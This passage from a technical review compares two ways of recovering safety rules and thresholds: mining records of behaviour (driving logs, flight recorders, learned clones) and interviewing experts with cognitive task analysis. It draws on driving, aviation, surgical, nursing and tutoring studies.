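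Engineers at Waymo met a similar problem with a real driving system. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network trained on about 30 million examples, equivalent to some 60 days of continuous driving. The network received the car's recent motion as an input, so it could learn to use the car's slowing down, rather than the stop sign, as the cue to stop. That cue was missing when the network itself was driving, because nothing had started to slow the car. The engineers removed the past motion from half of the training examples so that the network had to rely on other cues.

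The recordings also rarely showed how to recover from a mistake, because good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb or another car. A network that steered slightly wrong would reach a position unlike any in its training data, make a larger error there, and drift further. Bansal and colleagues therefore created synthetic examples. They moved the car sideways or turned it slightly in the middle of a recorded stretch of driving, then fitted a smooth path back to the original route.

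Some of these altered paths hit another vehicle or left the road. The researchers added penalties for both, so that the network could learn from the bad examples without copying them. They supplied these two prohibitions themselves because thirty million examples of drivers obeying them had not been enough to teach them to the network reliably.

In a later Waymo study, *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) compared imitation alone with imitation plus reinforcement learning. They used more than 100,000 miles of city driving and sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, adding simple rewards for safe driving reduced failures by more than 38 percent.

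### Closed-loop tests in 2025 and 2026

In a closed-loop test, the program's own actions determine what it encounters next, so a missing rule that hardly affects its score on recordings can cause a crash or a violation. Plant logs and surgical videos don't allow this kind of test unless someone builds a good enough simulator.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) ran four learned drivers in the CARLA simulator. The table gives violations per kilometre, with red-light figures from four benchmarks and stop-sign figures from only one of them, Town05 Long.

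| Driver | Red lights | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| MILE | Up to 1.71 | 0.73 |
| Transfuser | 0 to 0.21 | 1.54 |
| InterFuser | 0.11 to 0.69 | 0 |
| LMDrive | Up to 2.89 | 0 |

Transfuser was the best at red lights and the worst at stop signs, so learning one rule for intersections did not mean it had learned the other. Most red-light violations occurred when the light had been red for a while, so late decisions at yellow lights were not the usual cause. All four systems learned from programs driving in the simulator, so human bad habits can't explain the results either.

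The problem persisted in September 2026. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested planners, the part of an automated car that chooses its path, on 29 types of scenario involving traffic signs. Standard planners scored between 2.9 and 9.0 percent. Planners could evidently learn the rules, since training aimed specifically at the rules raised the score for obstacle scenarios from 3.7 percent to 90.8 percent, and for routing from at most 1.1 percent to 58.4 percent.

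A car that obeys the sign can still lose points by failing to reach its destination, so a low score does not always indicate a violation. One retrained planner violated a sign in only 3.4 percent of runs, and most of its remaining errors were navigation failures. Its violations were concentrated where the rule depends on other road users, such as at crosswalks and roundabouts, where compliance was about 81 percent.

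Later work has also extended imitation to account for danger, as ChauffeurNet did with synthetic near-collisions. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, point out that ordinary imitation penalises an error equally in every direction. On a racetrack, steering half a metre closer to the wall than the expert receives the same training penalty as steering half a metre further away. Their method adds a penalty for actions likely to lead to a state from which the car can't safely finish.

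To estimate that likelihood, the method uses failed runs as well as successful ones. It labels every state in a successful run as safe. It labels a state in a failed run as unsafe unless it lies among safe states, since a car that eventually crashed was probably safe for most of the lap. In simulated races, the method stayed within the limits more often than plain imitation did. It needs recorded failures, which are much easier to collect in a simulator than on a public road.

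*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios from written descriptions. A language model turns a description, such as a car cutting in too closely, into STL formulas, and software checks them. A solver then changes a recorded or simulated scene just enough to satisfy the formulas. It also works out how the threatened car could respond, because a planner can't be judged by a crash that no driver could have avoided.

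Learned planners failed more often in these scenes than in the originals, and retraining on the new scenes reduced failures in critical situations. The size of the improvement depended on one formula, which set the following gap in the response the planner had to imitate. As in ChauffeurNet, the planner became safer by learning from a limit that people had specified.

After a crash in simulation, engineers still have to work out which rule was missing. The car may have failed to see a pedestrian, ignored the right of way or braked too late. Some unsafe habits may not cause a crash in a test of reasonable length. For example, a program that had learned to follow one second behind the car ahead could drive for hours without crashing if the simulated cars never braked hard.

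### Where practice and traffic law conflict

Engineers can also translate rules directly from traffic law. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey work of this kind, including formulas for motorways and intersections based on German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, write the rule for traffic lights as

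$$G(\neg\,\text{green} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{in the intersection}).$$

A car that runs a red light at 9 m/s breaks this formula but satisfies the one fitted to drivers in Ann Arbor. A translated rule also covers situations that nobody recorded, and anyone can check it against the law. But laws contain vague terms, such as a requirement to keep a "sufficient" distance, which can be checked only after someone chooses a number. Recorded driving can inform that choice.

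Rules mined from recordings and rules translated from traffic law conflict most plainly over speed. On the Ann Arbor road, the legal limit is 15.6 m/s, while the limit fitted to the recordings is 25.5 m/s. Sohani and colleagues attribute the excess to drivers' preference for keeping up with surrounding traffic. A slow car among fast ones may be a hazard, but that would justify at most a limit at the traffic's usual speed, and the fitted limit is close to the highest speed recorded.

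In other cases, breaking the law is the safer choice. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* requires an automated car to swerve across a lane line when an object suddenly appears in front of it, provided this doesn't cause another collision. A strict translation of the lane rule would forbid this. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules so that a car may break a lower one, such as staying in its lane, to satisfy a higher one, such as avoiding a collision.

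Qi and colleagues weigh the rules instead of ranking them. Their measure of risk is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(z_t)\Big],$$

where $c(z_t)$ is the cost of a violation at time step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later events. Say crossing a solid line now costs 1, a collision costs 1,000, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A 1 percent chance of a collision ten steps ahead contributes about 3.5 to the risk, so the car should cross the line if that removes the danger. At a chance of 0.1 percent, the contribution is about 0.35, and the car should stay in its lane. Qi and colleagues designed the measure to resemble human judgement of risk, but experts set the costs.

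Following distance is harder to resolve because the recommended gap, the RSS gap and the gap drivers usually leave all differ, and each has drawbacks. Intel warns that some cautious settings would keep an automated car out of dense traffic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the RSS parameters as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness, which engineers can adjust to each society's expectations. Recorded driving can show which risks people in a given place tolerate. Regulators and the public, as well as engineers, should decide whether an automated car should take the same risks.

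## Interview studies of what experts can and cannot say

Recordings show how closely drivers follow the car ahead but not why, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods that use structured interviews and observation to identify the cues, judgements and decisions behind skilled work.

Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, advises analysts to read the manuals before interviewing anyone, so that they don't use an expert's time on textbook questions. But manuals omit some of what experts know. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected no take-offs until after lunch. A machine could check that rule, but an official procedure would probably not include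 it, and a log of her forecasts would not show what she saw from the window. She could state the rule easily, so it was unwritten but not tacit in Polanyi's sense.

The analyst also has to decide whom to interview. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) warn that the best people may be too busy or may dislike talking, and that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill.

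### The critical decision method

Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. It concentrates on unusual incidents, because most trained people can handle routine ones. The interviewer takes the expert through a single incident several times:

1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer asks for an event, preferably from the past three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. The expert tells the story from beginning to end with few interruptions.
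2. **Build a timeline.** They put the events in order and estimate how long each lasted. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US government's health research agency, recommends including what the person noticed and thought as well as physical events such as alarms.
3. **Probe each decision.** Wherever someone could have acted differently, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, what they wanted to achieve, what else they could have done and whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one.
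4. **Ask "what if".** The interviewer changes the circumstances, or asks what would have happened without the action and where a novice would have gone wrong.

Asking experts about earlier situations can uncover the origin of a rule. One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. A record of the incident would contain the order but not the memory that prompted it.

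The tank from the first section overflows at 100 percent, and its inlet valve takes ten minutes to act. In a hypothetical interview, one of its operators recalls a night when it nearly overflowed. According to the timeline, a second pump started with the level at 47 percent, and two minutes later, at 55 percent, the operator ordered the valve shut. The alarm sounded at 70 percent, and the level peaked at 95 percent.

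The interviewer asks why the operator acted before the alarm. "I heard the second pump start," the operator says, "and with both running it fills twice as fast." The interviewer asks what the operator would have done with only one pump running. "I'd have waited until about 75," the operator says, "and maybe 85" with that pump at half speed. The interviewer asks why the operator wouldn't wait longer, and the operator explains that the gauge reads a few points low when the liquid foams.

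One pump raises the level by 2 points a minute, so the three cases correspond to 4, 2 and 1 points a minute. Over the ten minutes the valve takes to act, the level would rise from 55, 75 or 85 percent to 95 in each case. With $h$ for the level, $q$ for the rise per minute and $s$ for "an order to shut the valve is in force", the analyst can write

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(h + 10q \geq 95 \rightarrow F_{[0,1]}\, s\big).$$

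The operator must order the valve shut within a minute of the projected level reaching 95 percent. The operator never stated this formula, and two of the three numbers behind it are for situations that did not occur that night. Applied to the event log, Li's procedure would have missed the valve order because it starts each episode at the alarm. A tight template would have set the limit just above 95 percent, with no sign that the operator had acted at 55.

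Klein and MacGregor found the cues behind quick decisions particularly hard to obtain. In their account, experts under time pressure rarely compare options. They recognise a situation as typical and consider the typical response first, moving to another only if that one won't work. An expert who considered only one option may have no true answer when an interviewer asks why they rejected the others, and may make one up.

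### Steps that surgeons leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts omit. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed those three and three more surgeons, and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps.

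| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number omitted while teaching | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, for only 13 percent of the action steps. In the interviews, they described 44 percent of the 46 steps when recalling the procedure freely and 66 percent after structured questions, which still left out about a third.

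The reference list also came from experts, so it could lack steps that every surgeon performs without noticing. The true omission rate would then be higher than reported. The list could also include one surgeon's unnecessary personal habit, and the study would then wrongly count an omission whenever another surgeon left it out.

Interviewing more experts fills some gaps much faster than others, and the steps that are hardest to put into words are the most likely to remain missing. If each expert independently has a 66 percent chance of describing a step, three experts will all miss it only about 4 percent of the time. But if a step is so automatic that each has only a 10 percent chance of mentioning it, six experts will all miss it about 53 percent of the time, since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$.

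*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study of colonoscopy, found similar omissions. The researchers filmed three surgeons with a reputation as outstanding teachers and told them to think aloud and be thorough. The surgeons explained how to perform 26 to 50 percent of the steps and mentioned 25 to 43 percent of the decisions. The researchers could find no established standard to score them against, so they drew the checklists of steps and decisions from interviews with the same three surgeons.

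One decision on the checklist is to determine how much you can push without causing harm. A safety specification for colonoscopy would need this limit, but the checklist does not specify a force or describe a sign that the limit is near. The interviews showed that surgeons judge such a limit but did not establish what it is.

### How nurses recognise a bowel disease

Interviews with nurses came closer to producing usable rules. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed neonatal intensive-care nurses using the critical decision method and learned of signs of infection that were absent from the literature of the time. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) applied the same method to necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature babies that kills 20 to 40 percent of those who develop it.

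Militello's team interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 less experienced ones. They asked each nurse for a case in which she or he had correctly suspected the disease, and also for a false alarm and a missed case. The textbooks already listed the common signs, but they concentrated on the abdomen and often didn't separate early signs from late ones. What the interviews added was mainly how to combine the signs:

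- One or two early abdominal signs, such as a growing girth, make an experienced nurse start looking for more.
- Two or more early abdominal signs together with signs of infection, such as a change of colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, usually lead the nurse to notify a doctor or the charge nurse.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means notifying the doctor immediately.

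With $e$ for the number of early abdominal signs, $i$ for "signs of infection" and $n$ for "the nurse notifies a doctor or the charge nurse", the middle guideline becomes

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(e \geq 2 \wedge i \rightarrow F_{[0,d]}\, n\big).$$

Someone would still have to choose the time $d$ and decide how much growth in girth counts as a sign. Girth alone is a weak sign, since nurses mentioned it in 29 percent of their assessments at the lowest level of concern and 19 percent of those at the highest.

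The interviews also can't show how often the combination occurs in babies without the disease, though hospital records could. Militello notes that all the early signs are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay. The false alarms show that nurses are sometimes wrong, but not how often, since a nurse who recounts one may have had two or fifty.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses and suggested that the less experienced ones, who had all worked as nurses for at least two years, may already have learned these strategies. The less experienced group had only five nurses, so the study could also have missed a real difference.

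Researchers still use the method for similar problems. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes interviews about how nurses recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The interviews supplied realistic scenarios for simulator training, and a panel of sepsis leaders then agreed on the course content over several rounds of questions.

### Thinking aloud at the furnace controls

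All these interviews rely on memory or on what an expert chooses to teach. Operators can instead say what they are thinking as they work. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974) studied people who divided electricity among five steel furnaces. The electricity board limited how much the works could use in each half-hour and charged heavily for any excess, but using less than the limit meant making less steel.

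Experienced operators and university students did the job on a simulator. Measures of control behaviour differed little between the groups, and participants made only nine or ten control actions an hour, too few to show how they made decisions. Bainbridge therefore recorded them thinking aloud and divided the transcripts into phrases, such as a reading of the current power use or a prediction about a furnace.

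The transcripts showed, as the actions had not, that inexperienced people initially cut the power whenever use was too high, while experienced operators checked whether a furnace was about to reach a stage that needed less. Suppose the limit is an average of 50 megawatts over half an hour, and the furnaces have averaged 55 for the first 20 minutes. They must average at most 40 for the last ten. If one furnace is about to finish a stage and bring the total down to 40, the operator should do nothing.

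Thinking aloud also explained some mistakes. An operator might plan to cut the power when one furnace changed stage, then cut it even though a change at another furnace had made this unnecessary.

But the operators rarely stated a strategy. They mentioned readings, predictions and choices, and Bainbridge had to work out by trial and error what made them move from one to the next. So even these transcripts contain the analyst's inferences as well as the operators' knowledge.

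In *Knowledge capture*, Duncan and Praetorius (1987) faced similar difficulties when they collected fault-diagnosis rules from process operators. Putting an operator's knowledge into words distorts it, and saying it aloud imposes a sequence on it. They propose testing how much knowledge the interviews captured by using the rules in training. If a rule helps trainees find faults, it contains useful knowledge, whether or not it describes how the expert thinks.

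Asking people to think aloud is of limited use for studying emergencies. Klein and MacGregor point out that researchers cannot schedule a real emergency and that people are usually unwilling to give a commentary during one. Researchers can, however, stage an emergency in a simulator and interview the crew afterwards.

### Can people report their own reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they name a cause that seems plausible. They tend to be right only when the real influence was both noticeable and plausible.

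In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review, people agreed to repeat a task with painful electric shocks. Those given a weak justification for repeating it reacted less to the shocks and learned faster than those given a good one, yet they didn't report significantly less pain. In another, people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result. When the experimenters asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

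Both findings apply to the tank interview. The operator might have reacted to a slight vibration in the floor but named the sound of the pump because that seemed a more plausible cause. The operator also knows that the tank nearly overflowed, and may now remember expecting it even if they didn't. This hindsight bias is hard to remove because experts usually choose incidents whose outcomes they know. Militello at least kept the nurses from describing only their successes by asking them for a false alarm and a missed case.

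In the 1980s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports, arguing that their accuracy depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can report what is passing through their attention as they work, but when they explain their reasons later, they may forget or infer them. Other critics reanalysed one of the experiments behind Nisbett and Wilson's argument and concluded that the participants did have access to what had influenced them.

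The two sides disagree less about plant operators than this suggests. Both could accept an operator's report of events, such as "the second pump started and the level was 55 percent", more readily than a report of reasons, such as "that is why I shut the valve". Bainbridge's recordings mostly contain reports of the first kind, whereas the critical decision method asks people to recall their reasons. Klein and MacGregor say that people seem to remember critical incidents well even after a year, because lives may have been at stake and they have discussed the events since. Discussion can also change a memory, so the analyst should compare the recalled timeline with the plant's log wherever the two overlap.

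An operator's limit can be sound even if the reason given for it is wrong. If the tank's gauge turned out to read correctly in foam, the five-point margin could still be wise because the valve is sometimes slow. The margin could also be a habit that the operator has learned to justify. An engineer would have to test the gauge and the valve to find out.

### Cost and agreement

Interviewing is slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that trained analysts need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and their own work on the colonoscopy took about 30 hours. At that rate, a plant with 50 one-hour procedures would need 1,500 to 1,750 hours, roughly a working year for one analyst. They also cite evidence from other fields that two to five experts are enough, but say that nobody knows the right number for surgery.

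Two analysts may also draw different conclusions from the same interview. Researchers often measure their agreement with the statistic kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. If two analysts agree on 90 percent of passages and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.8. In Militello's study, two raters independently coded 24 of the 117 assessments. Kappa was about 0.81 for the signs the nurses noticed, 0.82 for their level of concern and 0.74 for whether they suspected the disease, but only 0.50 for what they did. Actions, the part on which the raters agreed least, are what event logs record best. Sullivan and colleagues had only one analyst and so could not measure agreement at all.

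Analysts can shorten interviews by starting from records of ordinary work. For *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* (2023), Olin, Klinga and colleagues showed anaesthesia staff at three Finnish hospitals charts of tasks and interruptions based on earlier observations. The 15 interviews had a median length of 31 minutes. Two researchers analysed the first transcript separately and found similar themes. The results are mostly broad advice, such as preparing for emergencies and keeping teams stable, and would be hard to turn into formulas.

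A habit is not always easy to distinguish from a safety rule. One anaesthesiologist said in an interview that colleagues always did things the same way, "like an unwritten law", and that this was annoying at first but much safer. A routine that is no safer in itself than the alternatives can still prevent accidents if everyone in the room knows what will happen next.

### Language models as interviewers

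A language model could ask follow-up questions at little cost. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built a language-model interviewer that tries to document a company's data table by questioning employees. After each answer, the model updates its description of the table, scores the description from 0 to 10, lists what is missing and decides whether to continue with the same employee or move to another. It is instructed to lower the score for guesswork.

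In 864 simulated runs, the interviewer recovered the complete description 94.9 percent of the time. It did not need to speak to the only specialist, because the simulation had spread facts about the table among the specialist's colleagues.

The employees were language models too, and each fact they held was already in words. The test therefore measured how well the interviewer could find people and combine their answers, but not whether it could help someone describe what they do without noticing. The skills it measured would help collect rules that operators could state but have not been asked about. A real operator may also give a fluent but mistaken reason, and an interviewer that scores only completeness and confidence could accept it.

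## Studies that compare mined knowledge with elicited knowledge

Most researchers collect either records or interviews, so their results can't show which source recovers more of what an expert knows. A few studies have used both on the same task, and they show what each source tends to miss. None measured how well either source recovers a safety limit.

### Rules for diagnosing soybean diseases

Michalski and Chilausky published the best-known early comparison, on soybean diseases, in 1980. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the program PLANT/ds, which chose among 17 diseases using 41 facts that a grower could supply without a microscope.

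The program had two sets of rules. For one set, plant pathologists described how they make a diagnosis, and the researchers turned the descriptions into formal rules. For the other, a learning program worked out rules from a few hundred diagnoses that pathologists had made. The researchers ran both sets on 340 cases.

| Result | Pathologists' stated rules | Rules learned from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
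| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease anywhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The stated rules nearly always put the right disease on the list, so the pathologists had named useful symptoms. The rules mainly went wrong in ranking the diseases, which may be partly due to the scoring. The researchers gave a disease's important symptoms 80 percent of its score and the merely confirming ones 20 percent, and averaged the symptoms within each group.

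Downy mildew shows the problem. According to the paper, it is probably not the disease if any important symptom is missing. In a worked example, a plant has mildew on the upper side of its leaves instead of the lower, so one of seven important conditions fails, along with one of two confirming ones. Downy mildew still scores

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{6}{7} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.79.$$

That score is above the program's cutoff of 0.65 and close enough to the top score to keep downy mildew on the list. The formal rule had lost part of what the pathologists knew. The paper compares only two sets of rules. A third set, combining the pathologists' symptoms with weights fitted to the cases, would have shown how much of the gap came from the weights.

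The learned rules had a different weakness. The rule for purple seed stain has two alternative sets of conditions, one of which requires normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, but not a purple colour. Those conditions may be enough to tell 17 known diseases apart, but a new disease that affected the seeds in the same way would also match them.

Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that the learning program in the 1980 study already contained knowledge from experts. Their own experiment left out such knowledge. Students were given four facts about each of 100 imaginary lecturers, graded the lecturers on a five-grade scale, and then wrote rules to explain their grades. Only 14 of the 39 students completed the rules to their own satisfaction.

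For each student, the researchers fitted models to 70 percent of the grades and predicted the rest. The mean squared error was 0.32 for a neural network and 1.27 for the student's own rules, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.6 and 1.1 grades. The network did better for all 14 students. Grading took most of them under 20 minutes, and writing rules took over an hour. But the students weren't experts. The researchers also used the first draft of their rules, whereas developers of real expert systems revise rules many times.

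The experiment also measured only how well a model predicts someone's judgement. If a student overrated charming lecturers, the better model would copy that bias. In a control room, the better model would predict that an operator will raise the alarm limit, whether or not raising it is safe.

### Copying pilots in a simulator

In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) argue that some skills can be recovered only from behaviour. They say that people with real-time control skills ordinarily can't explain them, but that a learning program that sees enough of their behaviour can write rules that behave in much the same way. They call these rules "clones".

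The argument is most convincing for fast reactions, which leave no time for thinking in words, and weaker when an operator has ten minutes to decide whether to shut a valve.

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, applied the idea to a flight simulator. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, explain the procedure:

1. Three people each flew a simulated Cessna along the same route 30 times. The simulator logged about 90,000 control actions in total.
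2. The researchers divided the route into seven stages, from take-off to landing. They paired each action with the state of the aircraft shortly before it, to allow for reaction time.
3. For each pilot, a program built a decision tree for each of four controls in each stage, 28 trees in all. A decision tree is a series of questions, here about speed, height or angle, that ends in a control setting.
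4. The trees then flew the simulator.

The clones could complete the route, and they flew smoothly because the program cut away branches that reflected only a pilot's occasional slips. The researchers had to keep the three pilots' data apart because people fly the same route differently. One pilot can hold a steady height with the throttle and another with the elevators (the surfaces that tilt the nose up or down). Both techniques are habits that serve the same goal, and a pilot could switch between them without breaking any safety rule.

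Even a readable tree could mislead an engineer. One take-off tree pulls the stick back until the nose angle passes 4. Because the controls respond with a delay, the nose ends up at about 11, close to the pilot's usual angle. The rule flies the aircraft correctly, but an engineer could mistake 4 for the pilot's target.

The clones were also brittle because they linked situations directly to actions and contained no goals. They could fail completely in a situation the pilots had never met, much as Waymo's network did once it drifted from its recorded routes. Bratko (1997) argued that a reconstructed skill should include the operator's goals and the causes behind each action. Isaac and Sammut's system in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* later learned the goals and the control skill separately, and could reuse the learned manoeuvres on a route that included new manoeuvres.

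These experiments support the second step of Michie's argument more than the first. They show that a program can copy a skill from records, but the researchers did not use the simulator to test rules obtained by interviewing the same pilots.

### Strategies that pilots named and flight recorders kept

NASA worked in the opposite direction, first interviewing people and then searching for what they had described. For *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, the team interviewed 21 airline pilots and 12 tower controllers, asking for examples from their own experience, such as an unexpected event on a routine flight. The team drew 17 strategies from the answers, including preparing a backup plan and waiting for more information before deciding.

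The team then looked for two of the 17, both in flight-recorder data. It did not search traffic data for the controllers' strategies. The other 15 are untested, and nobody knows how many of them left a trace. Some probably can't leave one in flight-recorder data, because pilots said they listen for stress in a colleague's voice and keep track of their own workload, and a flight recorder measures neither.

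In one search, the team looked for pilots who acted early, before they ran out of time or space. The team trained a neural network on 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet and 500 that were not, to estimate from moment to moment how likely a flight was to end up too fast. Among the flights that were not too fast, the team then looked for those where the estimate rose and then fell. In one published example the crew selected a lower speed, and in the other they slowed the descent.

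The team published these two flights without reporting how many others fitted the pattern. The recordings show that the crews corrected the problem, but not whether they anticipated it. The crews might have been following a controller's instruction.

The other search concerned how pilots fit tasks into the time available. Before take-off, they must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to check them, but they choose when to do it. In 980 departures from Barcelona, pilots made 49 percent of the checks at a single turn, and 68 percent at one of five turns. The NASA team suggests that at the most popular turn pilots can see the queue for the runway and no longer have to find their way. Pilots could equally have picked up the habit from colleagues. The team recommends asking pilots who use the airport.

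Interviews and records disagree most clearly about how often something happens. Holbrook, Prinzel and colleagues, in *How Do Pilots and Controllers Manage Routine Contingencies During RNAV Arrivals?*, interviewed pilots and approach controllers about published arrival routes into Charlotte, North Carolina. Stephens, Prinzel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Use of High-Fidelity Simulator Research Methods*, compare their estimates with flight tracks:

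| Source | Share of arrivals that departed from the published procedure |
|---|---|
| Controllers' estimate | 30% |
| Pilots' estimate | 43% |
| Flight tracks | 84% |

Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a departure from the procedure. The track analysis allowed aircraft to be up to 300 feet from the published height and one mile from the route. A pilot told by a controller to descend late may not think of that as a departure. But people may also stop noticing departures that have become routine, which would make interviews a poor way to detect normalisation of deviance.

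Neither source settles whether the departures are good practice. Mumaw (2023) notes that the same adjustments can be evidence of a crew's skill or of procedures and cockpit displays that handle complexity poorly.

Pilots' voluntary incident reports supply some of the missing reasons. Feldman, Barshi and colleagues, in *Reports of Resilient Performance*, quote a captain who had learned that "this aircraft will not come down and slow down simultaneously". This is the kind of limit NASA was looking for in the recordings, but the quote contains no numbers. Another pilot took off without a required clearance and, on the next flight, put the checklist between the throttles as a reminder. A flight recorder would miss that precaution, and a keyword search of the reports could miss it too, because pilots seldom describe what they do as anticipating or learning.

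Stephens and colleagues observe that recordings, observers' notes and pilots' accounts are rarely available for the same events, so they planned a simulator study in which 12 crews would fly arrivals into Charlotte while researchers collected all three. Holbrook (2024) describes a simulator study of this kind, in which pilots flew an arrival through changing storms and then used memory cues to help them recall what they had been thinking.

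### Tutors' stated steps and steps inferred from their replies

The most controlled comparison is the maths tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues. It used real conversations between tutors and primary-school pupils, each ending in a pupil's mistake. An earlier research team had asked expert tutors to write the reply they would have given, and had drawn up a three-step method from interviews with four experts.

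Cho and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o, 320 of these conversations with both novice and expert replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. They recruited 100 people without maths tutoring experience for each of five groups and excluded those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Each participant replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the experts' average lead over the novices, so a smaller number means the novices did better.

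| What the novices received | Number of novices | Experts' lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 99 | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
| Model's steps, written without the conversations | 85 | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| Model's three steps from the conversations | 94 | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| Model's steps from the conversations, any number | 91 | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

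The last group beat the group with the interview steps by 0.52 points, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But when the model had to use three steps, as the interview method did, its steps were no better than the experts'. The advantage therefore depended on both the nine-step format and the conversations, since nine steps that the model wrote without the conversations helped less.

Most of the gain was in tone. The last group scored 0.82 points higher for caring than the interview group, while the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The model's list of eight steps began with acknowledging the pupil's effort and ended with encouragement, and about 60 percent of the replies from novices who used it opened with a phrase such as "Good try". The interview method included encouragement only as one of ten options within a step. So the model may have found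 something the experts had left too vague, but they could easily have put it into words.

Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed well with the model's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) and moderately for usefulness (0.54), so the scoring is less of a concern than the choice of model. When the researchers used an older, weaker model both to extract the steps and to write the replies, the interview steps worked better than the extracted ones.

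Tutoring lacks the physical hazards of plant work, and the experts wrote their replies on request, without a pupil waiting, whereas operators write logs during real work under time pressure. The model was also given a novice's and an expert's response to the same mistake, a contrast that plants could normally create only in a training simulator. The scores measured the quality of replies, not what pupils learned or whether anyone was safer. Average scores, which a polite opening can raise, also do not show whether a rule holds in the worst case, as a safety rule must.

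### What each source supplies

The table draws on these comparisons and on the plant, aviation and surgical studies in earlier sections.

| Kind of knowledge | Records of behaviour | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Exact numbers, which may reflect habit, equipment or delay | Rough numbers, or none, as with how hard to push in a colonoscopy |
| Order of steps | Good for actions the system logs | Incomplete, since surgeons leave out many steps |
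| Cues | Only what the instruments measure | Sounds, smells and appearances, if the expert is aware of them |
| Reasons | Almost none | Available, but possibly invented afterwards |
| Exceptions | Visible as unexplained departures, like the boiler's hot start | Good when the interviewer asks about a particular case |
| Frequency | Good, if the definition is clear | Poor, as at Charlotte |
| Rare events | Few or no examples | A few remembered incidents and answers to "what if" |

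Interviews and logs can also miss the same information. If operators react to a vibration that they don't consciously notice and that no sensor measures, neither source will reveal it.

### Combining experts' rules with data

In *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning*, Shiraz and Sammut let pilots state the rules they could and used flight logs for the rest. A ripple-down rule has the form "if this, do that, unless…", and each exception is stored with the case that prompted it. When the autopilot flew badly, the pilot paused the simulator, looked at the rule responsible and compared the current situation with the stored one. The difference became the condition for a new exception.

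Answering a question about one visible mistake is easier for an expert than describing a whole strategy from memory. When a pilot still couldn't explain the right response, usually because it had to be fast, the pilot flew that part by hand and a program learned new rules from the log. The pilot could also tell the program which measurements to consider first.

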